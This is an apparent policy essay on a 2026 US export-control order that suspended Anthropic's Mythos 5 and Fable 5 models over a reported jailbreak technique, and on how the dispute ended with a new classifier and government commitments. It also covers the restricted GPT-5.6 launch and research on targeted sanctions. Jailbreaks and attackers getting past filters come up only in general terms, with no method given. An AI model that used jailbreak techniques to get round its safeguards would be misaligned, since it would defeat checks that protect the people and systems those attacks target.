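The complaint that Anthropic would not act is harder to reject. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that there would have been no order if the company had tried to fix the problem or paused access instead of dismissing it. Anthropic did fix it within about two weeks, so a fix was possible, but officials wanted it in 90 minutes and, if Anthropic's sources are right, did not say exactly what was wrong.

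### How the models came back

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June and met Commerce officials the next day. By Tuesday the talks had stalled. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials were insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass, a standard that Anthropic and many specialists consider unachievable.

Mythos 5 returned first. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that talks had "yielded significant progress" and exempted a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) adds that Lutnick kept the controls on Fable 5 and reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports that the list included more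 than 100 American companies and federal agencies.

Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5, although it had fewer safeguards. The government knew who would be using Mythos 5, whereas anybody could sign up for Fable 5. The exemption also based access on employer instead of nationality. A Brazilian engineer at a listed company could use the model again, and Anthropic only had to know which company the request came from.

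Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier for Fable 5 that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also stops more harmless requests during ordinary coding. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes his notice, in which he cited a new evaluation of the "diversion risks". If officials did demand an unbreakable safeguard, they accepted a weaker one. Fable 5 was available worldwide on 1 July, but Anthropic was still negotiating Mythos 5 access for its other Glasswing partners, including those abroad.

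Most of what Anthropic promised in return had little to do with Amazon's finding. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists three commitments from a letter by Lutnick that Reuters saw. Anthropic would look for security risks and deal with them, cooperate on protocols for these models and future ones, and report malicious activity to the government. The company's own announcement goes into more detail:

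- Government evaluators get early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to the safeguards, with Anthropic staff working alongside them.
- Anthropic tells the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse. It also hands over new safeguards for independent testing and shares its threat reports before publishing them.
- It sets up teams for joint research and contributes computing power.
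- It helps to write a voluntary security standard for all developers of frontier models.

Anthropic says that these commitments combine existing cooperation with new proposals, so it's hard to tell how much of them resulted from the order. The company announced no deadlines. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

In sanctions terms, Lutnick used coercion, imposing a constraint on foreign users and lifting it in exchange for concessions from the developer. Anthropic never accepted the reason for the order, and in its account of the settlement it still described the reported behaviour as a borderline case involving routine defensive work.

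### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick sent an "is informed" letter. New export rules normally go through publication and public comment. With an "is informed" letter, BIS privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of transaction, and the requirement applies at once. Just Security notes that the department has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Kessler told the committee that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications, don't have to sign off on the letters.

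Lutnick cited two provisions, which Mayer Brown describes. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will end up with the military intelligence services of certain countries, among them China and Russia. The order, however, applied to people of every nationality, so citizens of countries not on that list, such as Denmark, would also have needed a licence.

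Two Republicans and two Democrats in the House, including Obernolte and Lieu, wrote to Lutnick about the restriction on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked what facts supported the finding of a military-intelligence risk, whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process required by the 2018 act, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the restriction lifted.

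The main legal dispute is over the word "export". Export law covers "technology" as well as goods. Under its *deemed export* rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. It isn't obvious that someone who types a question into Fable 5 and reads the answer has received any technology. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers whether Commerce might be controlling the weights, the answers or access to the running model.

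The weights fit the law best because they are the technology itself. But they never leave Anthropic's servers, so controlling them would affect only the company's foreign employees, including some of the researchers who might fix the problem.

Whether the model's answers count as technology is more debatable. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and instructions for a cyberattack could arguably qualify. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that Lutnick restricted the models themselves and didn't name any controlled items that their answers would help someone build.

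The order ended access to the models, but the department's own past guidance weighs against its power to do that. BIS issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown points out that these opinions are still on the BIS website. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote access, which would hardly be necessary if the department already had that power.

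Commerce's best reply is probably that a rival can distill a model by training its own model on the first one's answers. If enough questions can extract a model's abilities, access starts to look like a transfer. The essay in the Harvard Law Review responds by comparing models to ordinary programs. Engineers can, with difficulty, recover source code from a compiled program, yet the rules don't treat giving a compiled program to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export.

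Few lawyers thought the order was legally secure. Rozenshtein, who wrote the day before Bloomberg published the letter, found the legal framework at least plausible on its face. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, told Fortune that the order was "on very shaky legal ground" and might also raise free-speech problems, because courts have treated published code as protected speech. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former adviser at the Commerce Department, concluded from the published text that it "might not restrict API/chatbot access at all", according to Gizmodo. If that's right, Anthropic could have kept its chatbot running for everyone, though few companies would risk criminal prosecution on that reading.

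A court nearly ruled on whether the order was lawful. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued the government in Washington, The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion had built its platform around Fable 5 and wanted a judge to vacate the order. It argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, among other laws, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). It also argued that the order restricted informational materials, which Congress has shielded from some economic controls.

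Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, and Legion then dropped the suit. Its lawyer Diana Shutzer, quoted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), said the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". No judge ruled on that question, so BIS still has this power. Kessler told the committee that companies now know BIS can limit the spread of their models if they don't follow the president's voluntary review. The next company to receive such a letter will have the same incentive to settle before a court can rule.

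### The limit on GPT-5.6

While Anthropic was negotiating, the White House's cyber and science policy offices asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. A source explained that the model had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI rated the model below the "critical" level of its risk framework and thought it was better at helping people find and fix flaws than at reliably carrying out whole attacks.

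OpenAI agreed, with reservations, and opened GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies on 26 June, the day Lutnick let Mythos 5 return to its listed users. OpenAI had expected a staggered launch but not government approval of each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). In its announcement, OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

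A source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration cleared a wider release only after more CAISI tests and more meetings, for which OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington. Techopedia's *U.S. Government Had to Sign Off Before OpenAI Shipped GPT-5.6* confirms that GPT-5.6 went on general release on 9 July, which was 13 days after the limited launch.

A White House official denied that the administration had cleared anything. The official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted," since the president's executive order rules out mandatory licensing. That is formally correct, but Altman had discussed the model with Lutnick on 24 June, and Lutnick wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it.

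The limit on GPT-5.6 only delayed users' access, because nobody had built anything on the model yet. Fable 5 had been out for only three days when it was restricted, but customers such as Legion already depended on it. A government that wants to limit a model to vetted users will disrupt them least if it acts before the release, provided that it has tested the model by then. Anthropic says that the government took part in testing Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, and the objections came only afterwards.

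### Why the narrower terms worked

The June order became a full suspension because it depended on a fact about users that Anthropic couldn't check. The replacement terms instead limited which organisations had accounts and which requests the filter let through, both of which the company could control. Lutnick could have started with terms like these. Anthropic already had a list of Mythos 5 partners on 12 June, and an order that froze the list or removed doubtful names would have left most of them with access. But officials had lost confidence in Anthropic's choices, and may have needed the two weeks to vet more than 100 organisations themselves.

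Fable 5 was more difficult, because no list could cover a product for the general public and the new classifier took time to build. A crude filter that refused every security-related request might have worked as a stopgap, though it would have annoyed many programmers. But Lutnick's letter required a licence for foreign users whatever the safeguards, so adding a filter would not have removed the requirement.

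Anthropic could follow the narrower terms, and officials accepted them. It is unknown whether the terms prevented any attacks. Anthropic said on 12 June that nobody had shown it a jailbreak of Fable 5 that led to harm, and the suspicion about a Chinese group remains unconfirmed. Because there was no known misuse before the order, a drop afterwards cannot be measured.

It is also unclear why the dispute ended so quickly. The new safeguards may have satisfied the officials, but both sides also had other reasons to settle. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation of nearly a trillion dollars, and Bove notes that open hostility with the administration could have hindered the sale. The government risked weakening confidence in the American AI industry if the ban continued. A company with less at stake might have refused to settle before a ruling, and one based abroad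 might have ignored the letter.

Officials may have treated OpenAI more gently because it cooperated early, because they had learned from the problems two weeks before, or because they disliked Anthropic. Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic.

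## Do targeted sanctions work?

The June restrictions covered only two companies, and nobody knows whether they prevented an attack. Governments have used targeted sanctions widely since the mid-1990s, however, and researchers have assessed them case by case. Most estimates of their success rate fall between one case in ten and one in three, depending on the governments' goals and how the researchers define success.

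### From the Iraq embargo to smart sanctions

Before 1990 the UN Security Council had imposed sanctions only twice, on Rhodesia and South Africa. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the Council banned nearly all trade with it. *Sanctions Sometimes Smart* (Drezner, 2011), a review of the research, describes the result as extreme even for an embargo. Iraq's economy shrank by about half, a family's monthly food cost 250 times as much after five years, and one estimate put the excess deaths among young children at 100,000 or more.

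The embargo kept Saddam Hussein from developing weapons of mass destruction, which many scholars would now count as a success at constraining him. But he stayed in power and persuaded much of the world to blame the UN. Most policymakers had expected a coup within months, and they judged the embargo a failure.

Scholars then asked why governments had complied so little despite the heavy damage. One explanation was that a trade ban makes goods scarce, and an authoritarian ruler can give those goods to supporters. These supporters, who could change the government's policy, may even gain from the ban while everyone else suffers. On this view, sanctions aimed at supporters would give them a reason to press the ruler to give in.

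In 1995, the UN Security Council's five permanent members promised to limit the harm that future sanctions would do to the most vulnerable people (Portela, 2016, *Are European Union sanctions “targeted”?*). Switzerland, Germany and Sweden then sponsored expert meetings on how to design and enforce narrower sanctions. The UN has imposed no new comprehensive embargo since 1994, and the EU has never imposed one.

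Portela points out that the 1995 promise was purely humanitarian. Supporters added only later, at the expert meetings, that targeted sanctions would also work better. Most of the research on effectiveness has tested this second claim.

Targeted sanctions take several forms, and some are much narrower than others. The Targeted Sanctions Consortium's *Designing United Nations Targeted Sanctions* (2012), a guide by a group of scholars and officials who studied every major UN case, ranks them from narrowest to broadest:

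1. Measures against named people and organisations. An asset freeze blocks their money and forbids others to give them more, and a travel ban keeps them from crossing borders.
2. Diplomatic sanctions, such as limits on a government's embassy staff.
3. Arms embargoes, including bans on parts for nuclear weapons.
4. Bans on a commodity that pays for a war, such as diamonds or timber.
5. Transport bans, for example on all flights from a country.
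6. Limits on a core part of the economy, such as oil or banking.

An oil ban hurts almost everybody in a country that depends on oil, so it comes close to a full embargo. The UN rarely relies on only one type of sanction. *UN sanctions and peace negotiations* (Biersteker, 2015) reports that 87% of UN sanctions episodes included an arms embargo and 73% included measures against named people or organisations. On average, the UN used at least three types at once.

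Measures against AI models differ in breadth in much the same way. Closing the accounts of known offenders resembles an asset freeze, while disabling a capability for every user is more like a ban on diamonds, because it also stops legitimate users.

### How often they succeed

The usual baseline for how often sanctions work comes from the database of the Peterson Institute, a think tank in Washington. Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott published the first version in 1985 with 103 cases, and the third edition had 174, from 1914 to 2000, according to *Economic Sanctions in Flux* (Early and Cilizoglu, 2020). For each case they scored how far the government imposing the sanctions got what it wanted and how much the sanctions contributed, then multiplied the two scores. By this measure, sanctions succeed about a third of the time. The figure covers embargoes and targeted measures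 together, so it can't show whether targeted measures do better or worse than embargoes.

The Targeted Sanctions Consortium divided the 23 sanctions regimes that the UN imposed between 1991 and 2014 into 63 episodes, each a period in which the measures and their purpose stayed roughly the same. This matters because a regime can last for decades and change purpose completely, as the UN's sanctions on Somalia have done since 1992.

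Researchers then judged each episode separately on whether it coerced the target, constrained it or sent a signal. For each aim, they scored how far the UN achieved it from 1 to 5 and how much the sanctions contributed from 0 to 5. An episode counted as effective only if it scored at least 4 for the outcome and at least 3 for the contribution, meaning that the sanctions had at least reinforced other measures.

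The Security Council imposed sanctions on Libya to make it hand over two suspects in the 1988 bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. In April 1999 Libya delivered them to a Scottish court sitting in the Netherlands, and it later paid compensation and renounced terrorism. The researchers gave the case a 4 for coercion because the terms differed slightly from the UN's original demands.

The results for each aim were:

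| Aim | Effective | Mixed | Ineffective | Effective in the preliminary 2012 count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coerce | 10% | 10% | 80% | 13% |
| Constrain | 27% | 17% | 56% | 42% |
| Signal | 27% | 30% | 43% | 43% |

Overall, 38 of 175 attempts succeeded, or 22%. Biersteker, who directed the project with Sue Eckert, notes that this average overstates how well sanctions work, because it counts successful signaling the same as successful coercion, which is much harder.

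The last column shows that these counts are imprecise. The Targeted Sanctions Consortium counted 22 successful constraints in 56 episodes in 2012, but only 16 in 63 episodes in 2015. Adding cases can't remove old successes, so the researchers must have reversed some verdicts or redrawn the boundaries of some episodes. The consortium had itself cautioned that such databases contain thousands of "semi-subjective judgments". Still, constraint worked about three times as often as coercion in both counts.

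Success also depended on the problem the sanctions addressed. UN sanctions constrained terrorism in two thirds of the episodes that aimed to do so. After September 2001, al-Qaeda almost completely lost the ability to move money across borders through ordinary banks. But in seven episodes aimed at the nuclear programmes of Iran and North Korea, UN sanctions achieved none of the three aims.

### Are they better than ordinary sanctions?

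Shagabutdinova and Berejikian (2007), in *Deploying Sanctions while Protecting Human Rights*, made the most direct statistical comparison. They took the 1990 edition of the Peterson database and removed cases such as wartime embargoes, which left 92. They classified financial sanctions, such as frozen accounts, refused loans and aid cuts, as smart sanctions and compared them with trade sanctions. They controlled for the target's political system, its dependence on trade with the sanctioning country, the use of force and several other factors.

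Financial sanctions were much more successful than trade sanctions. In an otherwise average case, they had a 25% chance of winning a full concession to a major demand, compared with 6% for trade sanctions. The chance of getting no concession was 13% for financial sanctions and 44% for trade sanctions. Combining the two worked about as well as financial sanctions alone, but the combined cases lasted longer.

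This finding favors smart sanctions, but the cases all began before 1990, when hardly anyone used the term. Drezner adds that most of the financial sanctions were cuts in aid, which governments tend to give to their allies. The study didn't control for alliances. An ally that depends on aid may give in because it values the relationship, so the result may be weak evidence that freezing a hostile general's bank account would work.

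David Lektzian tested the older assumption that sanctions work by causing pain, so more pain should bring more obedience. He analysed 104 cases from before 1990 and did case studies of 12 UN sanctions, most of them later. *The Humanitarian Consequences of Economic Sanctions*, from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), summarises his conclusion that costly sanctions were no more likely to succeed than less costly ones. If this is right, a government loses little effectiveness by choosing narrower sanctions.

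Other researchers disagree. Drezner cites several statistical studies in which sanctions won more concessions when they cost the target more. David Cortright and George Lopez, who helped develop the idea of targeted sanctions, concluded from the UN cases of the 1990s that comprehensive sanctions had been more effective than targeted ones. Two studies of civil wars found that full embargoes ended the wars sooner than targeted sanctions did.

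Drezner concluded in 2011 that smart sanctions were more humane than broad ones but no better at winning concessions, and in many ways worse. He suspected that they rely too heavily on discontent among the elite. If a ruler can protect the elite, smart sanctions have no other way to create pressure, whereas a broad embargo may also cause public unrest. He considered these conclusions preliminary because statistical studies had covered few modern cases.

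*The targeting of economic sanctions* (Djankov and Su, 2025) examined how well sanctions over 30 years fit their purpose. It found that those the United States imposed alone were "often off the mark", while UN sanctions tended to be well targeted. Sanctions meant to protect democracy or resolve conflicts matched their stated goals best. But matching a goal is a weaker achievement than winning a concession. In the consortium's data, UN sanctions in support of democracy sent an effective signal two thirds of the time but never coerced anyone.

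The American result matters because the best data cover UN sanctions, and the UN now imposes few of the world's sanctions. *Understanding and improving sanctions today* (Sabatini and Isard, 2025) counted 596 active sanctions on governments and economic sectors at the end of 2023. The United States was responsible for 47% of them and the UN for 6%. A Commerce Department order to an AI company has more in common with the American cases because one government issues it on its own authority.

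### Why the success rates are hard to read

The measured success rate of sanctions depends heavily on what counts as success. Robert Pape re-examined the Peterson cases in 1997 and put the rate at about 5% instead of 34%, partly because he thought military force explained some of the results. In a newer database, Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES), targets made partial or total concessions in 30% of cases, and another 25% ended in a negotiated settlement. The success rate is therefore 30% if settlements are excluded and 55% if they are counted.

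A comparison by Biersteker and van Bergeijk has the same problem. They argue that targeted sanctions are not significantly less effective than comprehensive ones, since the consortium's average success rate is 22% and the Peterson figure for all sanctions is 33%. But the 22% includes success at signaling, while the Peterson researchers mainly asked whether a government got the policy result it wanted. That is closer to the consortium's test for coercion, which the UN met only 10% of the time. Comparing 10% with 33% looks much worse for targeted sanctions, although the two projects scored their cases differently.

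Threats cause a different distortion. If a government threatens to freeze a company's assets and the company complies immediately, the case doesn't appear in a database of imposed sanctions. Early and Cilizoglu explain that such databases therefore omit the most easily persuaded targets, so success rates understate what the policy as a whole achieves. The TIES researchers began recording threats for this reason. The GPT-5.6 case would also be missing from a list of official orders, because OpenAI limited its launch when the White House asked.

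Governments also don't choose their targets at random. The Security Council usually acts late, when a situation is already violent or getting worse, so the UN's low success rate partly reflects hard cases. Over three decades, more than 78% of all sanctions targeted non-democracies, which researchers generally find harder to coerce. But aid cuts mostly affect dependent countries, which are probably easier to coerce. If one kind of sanction seems to work better, the reason may only be that governments use it on weaker opponents.

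Data on how long sanctions last can be misleading in a similar way. Biersteker and van Bergeijk report that about 40% of successful attempts to change behaviour succeeded in the first year, while more than 60% of failed attempts lasted over three years. They conclude that sanctions work best early, before the target adapts. That is plausible, but governments normally lift sanctions once they work, so successful sanctions would tend to be short even if targets didn't adapt.

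Sanctions are never used alone, and this is the hardest problem in judging whether they work. According to Biersteker, diplomacy accompanied UN sanctions in 97% of episodes, regional sanctions in 77%, peacekeepers in 59% and military force in 55%. In 2003, for example, the UN banned Liberia's timber exports, and within weeks President Charles Taylor agreed to a ceasefire. By then rebels had come within ten kilometres of the capital, and a war crimes court had indicted him. The consortium counts the episode as an effective constraint on Taylor's government, but Biersteker thinks the fighting and the indictment probably did more to bring about the ceasefire.

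Such overlaps make it risky to draw rules from the data. Biersteker and van Bergeijk found, for instance, that a single type of UN sanction never worked by itself and that success usually took three or four types together. But the consortium's guide mentions arms embargoes that the UN imposed alone and only after long delays, as in Somalia, and the delay may explain the failure just as well as the lack of other measures does. The finding therefore may not justify telling AI regulators to combine at least three measures. The guide describes its findings as correlations and warns against inferring causes from them.

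Finally, Early and Cilizoglu point out that most of what scholars know about sanctions comes from twentieth-century cases, usually of one state putting pressure on another through trade. Governments now more often target people and firms, and do so through the financial system. Early and Cilizoglu call for new models of how firms respond, which is also the gap in the research that matters most for AI companies.

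### Compared with what?

Defenders of sanctions reply that a policy with a low success rate can still be a good one. Biersteker and van Bergeijk argue that a government has to judge sanctions against the alternatives. If diplomacy has stalled and an invasion would kill thousands, a measure that works one time in ten may be the best choice available. REDRESS, which campaigns for victims of torture, makes a similar case in *Evaluating Targeted Sanctions* (2023). It concedes that targeted sanctions won't achieve all their stated goals alone, but says that their direct effect on the perpetrator may compare favourably with that of other tools.

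The argument is sound, but governments can use it to excuse almost anything if nobody makes the comparison. Drezner suspects this has happened. He cites Michael Brzoska's finding that arms embargoes changed the target's behaviour less than 8% of the time, even as the governments that imposed them became more satisfied with them. Targeted sanctions disrupt little trade and attract little criticism, so a government can keep them for years and appear to be doing something. Sabatini and Isard recommend that governments announce a limited goal at the outset, decide what to do if the sanctions fail, and agree on how to measure success and unintended harm.

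A partial measure against a dangerous AI model will usually stop less misuse than full suspension, but it also interferes less with legitimate use. Compared with doing nothing, it may prevent some attacks but burden honest users. An imperfect filter could therefore be the right choice even if a determined attacker sometimes gets past it, depending on how much harm one successful attack would do. A filter that stops nine in ten attempts is useful against scams but might not be enough against bioweapon design.

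### What carries over to AI models

The 10% success rate for coercion is weak evidence of how an AI company will respond to its own government, which has far more leverage over it than most countries have over the states they sanction. Leverage matters among states too. Biersteker and van Bergeijk calculate that sanctions succeed almost half the time when trade between the two countries exceeds 10% of the target's economy. The UN also often uses sanctions to demand that a ruler give up power or that an armed group stop fighting, and some of those people may fear for their lives if they comply, whereas a developer ordered to fix a safeguard risks money and customers.

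Targets of coercion are more likely to comply with a narrow demand, such as holding an election or handing over suspects, than with a general one to improve human rights, and the same is probably true of AI companies. "Block this jailbreak" is a narrow demand, whereas even a willing company would have to guess what "make the model safe" requires. In June, Anthropic needed only about two weeks to build a filter against one specific technique.

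Constraint is the closest match for most restrictions on a model, but its 27% success rate isn't a forecast for AI either. The UN depends on its member states to enforce sanctions, through customs officers, banks and port authorities in nearly two hundred countries. The consortium found that failed attempts at constraint tended to involve weaker enforcement, with fewer frozen assets and fewer ships detained. The developer of a hosted model can enforce a restriction on its own servers, so if it complies, many of the ways UN sanctions fail don't apply.

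Compliance solves only part of the problem, however. Banks did what the UN asked after 2001, but even effective constraints left some targets able to move money through informal channels. Similarly, a developer can fully comply with an order while blocked users switch to another model. An evaluator should therefore judge the order by its effect on misuse and assess the developer's compliance separately.

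A regulator could use the consortium's two scales to rate how much harder the misuse became and how much of that change came from the order rather than from other causes, such as arrests or better security among the victims. The regulator could also have better evidence than sanctions researchers, who mostly rely on reports by UN expert panels. A developer's logs can show how many requests a new filter blocked and whether the same accounts kept trying, but not what those users did after they left.

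## Whom do targeted measures hurt besides their targets?

A developer's logs are also a poor guide to how much a restriction harms honest users. Sanctions researchers have tried for thirty years to measure the harm sanctions do to people they don't target, usually by estimating deaths. They disagree about how many people sanctions kill, but they have described fairly clearly how a measure aimed at a few people can hurt many others.

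### Iraq and its exemptions

Iraq imported about 70% of its food when the UN imposed its embargo in 1990, and the embargo stopped most of the oil exports that paid for it. Bombing in 1991 also damaged the country's water, power and sewage systems. Unicef, the UN children's agency, surveyed child deaths there in 1999. Saddam Hussein's government supplied the interviewers in the centre and south. The results indicated that young children were dying at more than twice the rate of ten years earlier. Unicef's director said half a million fewer children would have died if the progress of the 1980s had continued.

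Those figures were false. Dyson and Cetorelli (2017), in *Changing views on child mortality and economic sanctions in Iraq*, compared them with three large surveys from 2004, 2006 and 2011. The 1999 data showed 131 deaths before the age of five per 1,000 births in the late 1990s, while the later surveys all showed around 40 and only a slight rise after 1990. The organisers of the 2004 survey suspected that mothers were leaving deaths out, so they interviewed every household again and still found a low rate. Dyson and Cetorelli conclude that the Iraqi government rigged the 1999 data to get the sanctions lifted. The estimate of 100,000 excess deaths that Drezner cites is also hard to reconcile with the later surveys.

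Dyson and Cetorelli accept that the embargo greatly reduced Iraq's ability to import food and medicine, but they think food rationing and the regime's growing skill at evading sanctions softened the effect.

The UN also tried to soften its embargo on Iraq. From late 1996, its Oil-for-Food Programme let Iraq sell oil to pay for humanitarian goods. Gordon (2025), in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book of essays on sanctions, describes how little this could achieve when officials reviewed imports item by item. The United States and Britain, which pressed for the strictest controls, put goods "on hold", sometimes for years, instead of refusing them outright. Iraq could get permission to buy a water treatment plant but be unable to run it because the generator was held up as a "dual use" item that the army might want.

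The suspicion behind the holds had some basis. At a 2005 hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives, a member quoted an estimate by the government's audit office that Saddam's regime had collected $10.1 billion illegally between 1997 and 2002. Oil smuggling brought in $5.7 billion of this, and surcharges and kickbacks on the programme's contracts brought in the rest. One investigator, John Fawcett, testified that corrupt suppliers charged $2,500 for a ton of baby formula that normally cost $2,000 and split the extra $500 with Iraqi officials. So the regime made money from the exemption, even as the checks meant to prevent diversion kept a generator from a water plant.

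### Do narrower sanctions spare civilians?

Supporters of targeted sanctions thought they had solved the problem of harm to bystanders. The Fourth Freedom Forum, an American foundation that David Cortright led for many years, stated that "in no case" had targeted or selective UN measures caused serious humanitarian harm. Cortright had helped develop these sanctions, so the foundation was not neutral.

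Gordon thinks the label "targeted" is misleading. She points to the UN's measures against North Korea, which cover coal, iron, textiles, seafood, shipping and international payments. Cuts in oil imports affect irrigation pumps and the lorries that carry crops. Many women lost their factory jobs because of the textile ban and were pushed into informal work that was less safe and paid less. In her earlier article, *Smart Sanctions Revisited* (2011), she argued that some of the problems with targeted sanctions were permanent, because they came from conflicting interests or from logistics that nobody could fix.

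The two sides are partly describing different measures. Freezing a general's bank account and banning a country's main exports can both count as targeted, and Gordon's strongest examples are broad measures like the export ban. They don't show that sanctions on a few named people harm a population. In *Civilian Wellbeing and Humanitarian Access in the Context of Targeted Sanctions*, a report for the Swedish Red Cross, Lundqvist and Hultman (2022) cite a study in which major economic sanctions had severe effects on health and minor ones did not. They conclude that the literature on targeted sanctions is divided. One study associates arms embargoes with less violence in civil wars, while another finds that targeted sanctions worsen human rights more than conventional ones do.

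### The mortality estimates

*Effects of international sanctions on age-specific mortality* (Rodríguez, Rendón and Weisbrot, *The Lancet Global Health*, 2025) gives the largest estimate of deaths. The study compared death rates in 152 countries from 1971 to 2021, in years with and without American, EU or UN sanctions. It controlled for income, schooling, democracy, war and other factors, and gave more weight to unsanctioned countries that resembled the sanctioned ones.

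Death rates under sanctions were almost 9% higher for children under five and 2.4% higher for people aged 60 to 80. Applying these results to the populations of sanctioned countries gives an estimated 564,258 deaths a year between 2012 and 2021 from unilateral sanctions, which the United States or the EU imposed without the UN. The 95% confidence interval is about 368,000 to 761,000. By comparison, battles killed about 106,000 people a year in that period. American sanctions accounted for most of the effect.

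Sanctioned countries are often in trouble already, so war, misrule or economic collapse may have led to both the sanctions and the deaths. Rodríguez and colleagues reply mainly that mortality was not already rising unusually in the years just before sanctions, and that it climbed steadily afterwards. Infant deaths were about 6% higher in the first three years of economic sanctions and more than 10% higher after six years.

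Rodríguez and colleagues also estimated the effect of sanctions using how far a country's votes in the UN General Assembly differ from those of the United States and Europe, on the assumption that this makes sanctions more likely without itself affecting health. With this method, sanctions still raised infant mortality. However, the unilateral sanctions behind the headline figure had a significant effect only on babies in their first year, while the headline figure counts deaths at all ages. The method also fails if governments that vote against the West tend to run their economies badly. Rodríguez and colleagues acknowledge this, and report that most of their results hold when they control for trade and economic policy.

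There are reasons to be cautious about the exact number. The main calculation uses a yes-or-no variable for sanctions, so it assigns the same average effect to a near-embargo and to much milder measures. Many death rates in poor countries are themselves estimates. Pinna Pintor, Suhrcke and Hamelmann (2023) warn in *The impact of economic sanctions on health and health systems* that under-reporting can persist in such data and can have the same hidden causes as the sanctions. Francisco Rodríguez, a co-author of the study, declared that he owns a consultancy on Venezuela and has testified as an expert in litigation involving the country.

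An earlier study of 98 countries by Gutmann and colleagues also found harm, but it associated the larger loss of life expectancy with UN sanctions. That loss was 1.2 to 1.4 years, about three times the loss under American sanctions. Rodríguez and colleagues found no significant effect of UN sanctions at any age. They don't conclude that UN sanctions are harmless, because their estimates are too imprecise to rule out a substantial effect.

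Iran doesn't fit the pattern well. It has lived under some of the longest and heaviest sanctions anywhere, yet Majdzadeh (2026), in *Life expectancy is a late signal of sanctions-related harm*, sees no clear break in its life expectancy when sanctions changed. Majdzadeh doesn't defend sanctions, and had co-signed a letter, *Beyond national resilience* (Sajadi, Moradi-Lakeh and colleagues, 2025), that called the Lancet evidence "compelling". He thinks households and the health system absorbed much of the damage, which appeared as medicine shortages, higher bills and interrupted treatment.

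Pinna Pintor and colleagues reviewed the wider literature on sanctions for the World Health Organization and found 31 studies that estimated an effect on health. They excluded four because of suspected fraud in the underlying surveys. Of the other 27 studies, 21 found consistent harm, two found the opposite and four were mixed. Most had several serious weaknesses, and only one of the 31 used methods designed to imitate an experiment. Broad economic sanctions very probably kill people, but the research can't yet support a precise death toll and offers little evidence that the narrowest measures kill anyone.

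### How a narrow rule becomes a broad one

A narrow measure can still cut off people it doesn't name if the companies that apply it are more cautious than it requires. A bank might, for example, drop a small charity that pays nurses in Syria, because American regulators can penalise banks for breaking sanctions even by honest mistake. The penalties can be huge. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas agreed to pay almost $9 billion, though in that case staff had deliberately hidden payments involving Sudan, Iran and Cuba.

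To avoid a penalty, a bank has to check every recipient, and the owners behind every supplier, against several countries' sanctions lists. Arabic names have many spellings in English, so the searches produce false matches that someone has to clear by hand. If the account earns the bank $1,000 a year and the checks cost $3,000, the bank loses money on it. Even if the checks were free, a one-in-100,000 chance each year of a $500 million penalty would have an expected cost of $5,000.

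The bank loses only $1,000 in fees by closing the charity's account, since regulators rarely punish banks for turning away lawful customers. The same calculation applies to the next charity that works in Syria, so the bank may stop serving the whole country. A transfer may also pass through several banks, and any one of them can refuse it.

In a 2017 survey by the Charity & Security Network, two thirds of American nonprofits working abroad reported trouble with banks. Delayed transfers affected 37%, and 6% had lost an account. Even a delay can be serious if the money was for vaccines or wages.

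Aid organisations also risk severe penalties if they help a listed person, and they must make sure that their goods don't benefit one indirectly. According to Chatham House, the London think tank, aid groups often report that over-compliance reduces donations even where food and medicine are exempt.

### The remedies

Governments have mostly tried to tell banks and aid workers in advance what is safe. They can issue a *general licence*, which permits a whole category of transactions, instead of making each organisation apply for its own permit. Tostensen and Bull (2002), in *Are Smart Sanctions Feasible?*, distinguish three kinds of exemption: for named institutions such as the Red Cross, for listed goods such as vaccines, and for a particular country's needs. They report that reviewing goods item by item creates huge backlogs, so experts usually recommend exempting institutions and adapting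 other exemptions to the country.

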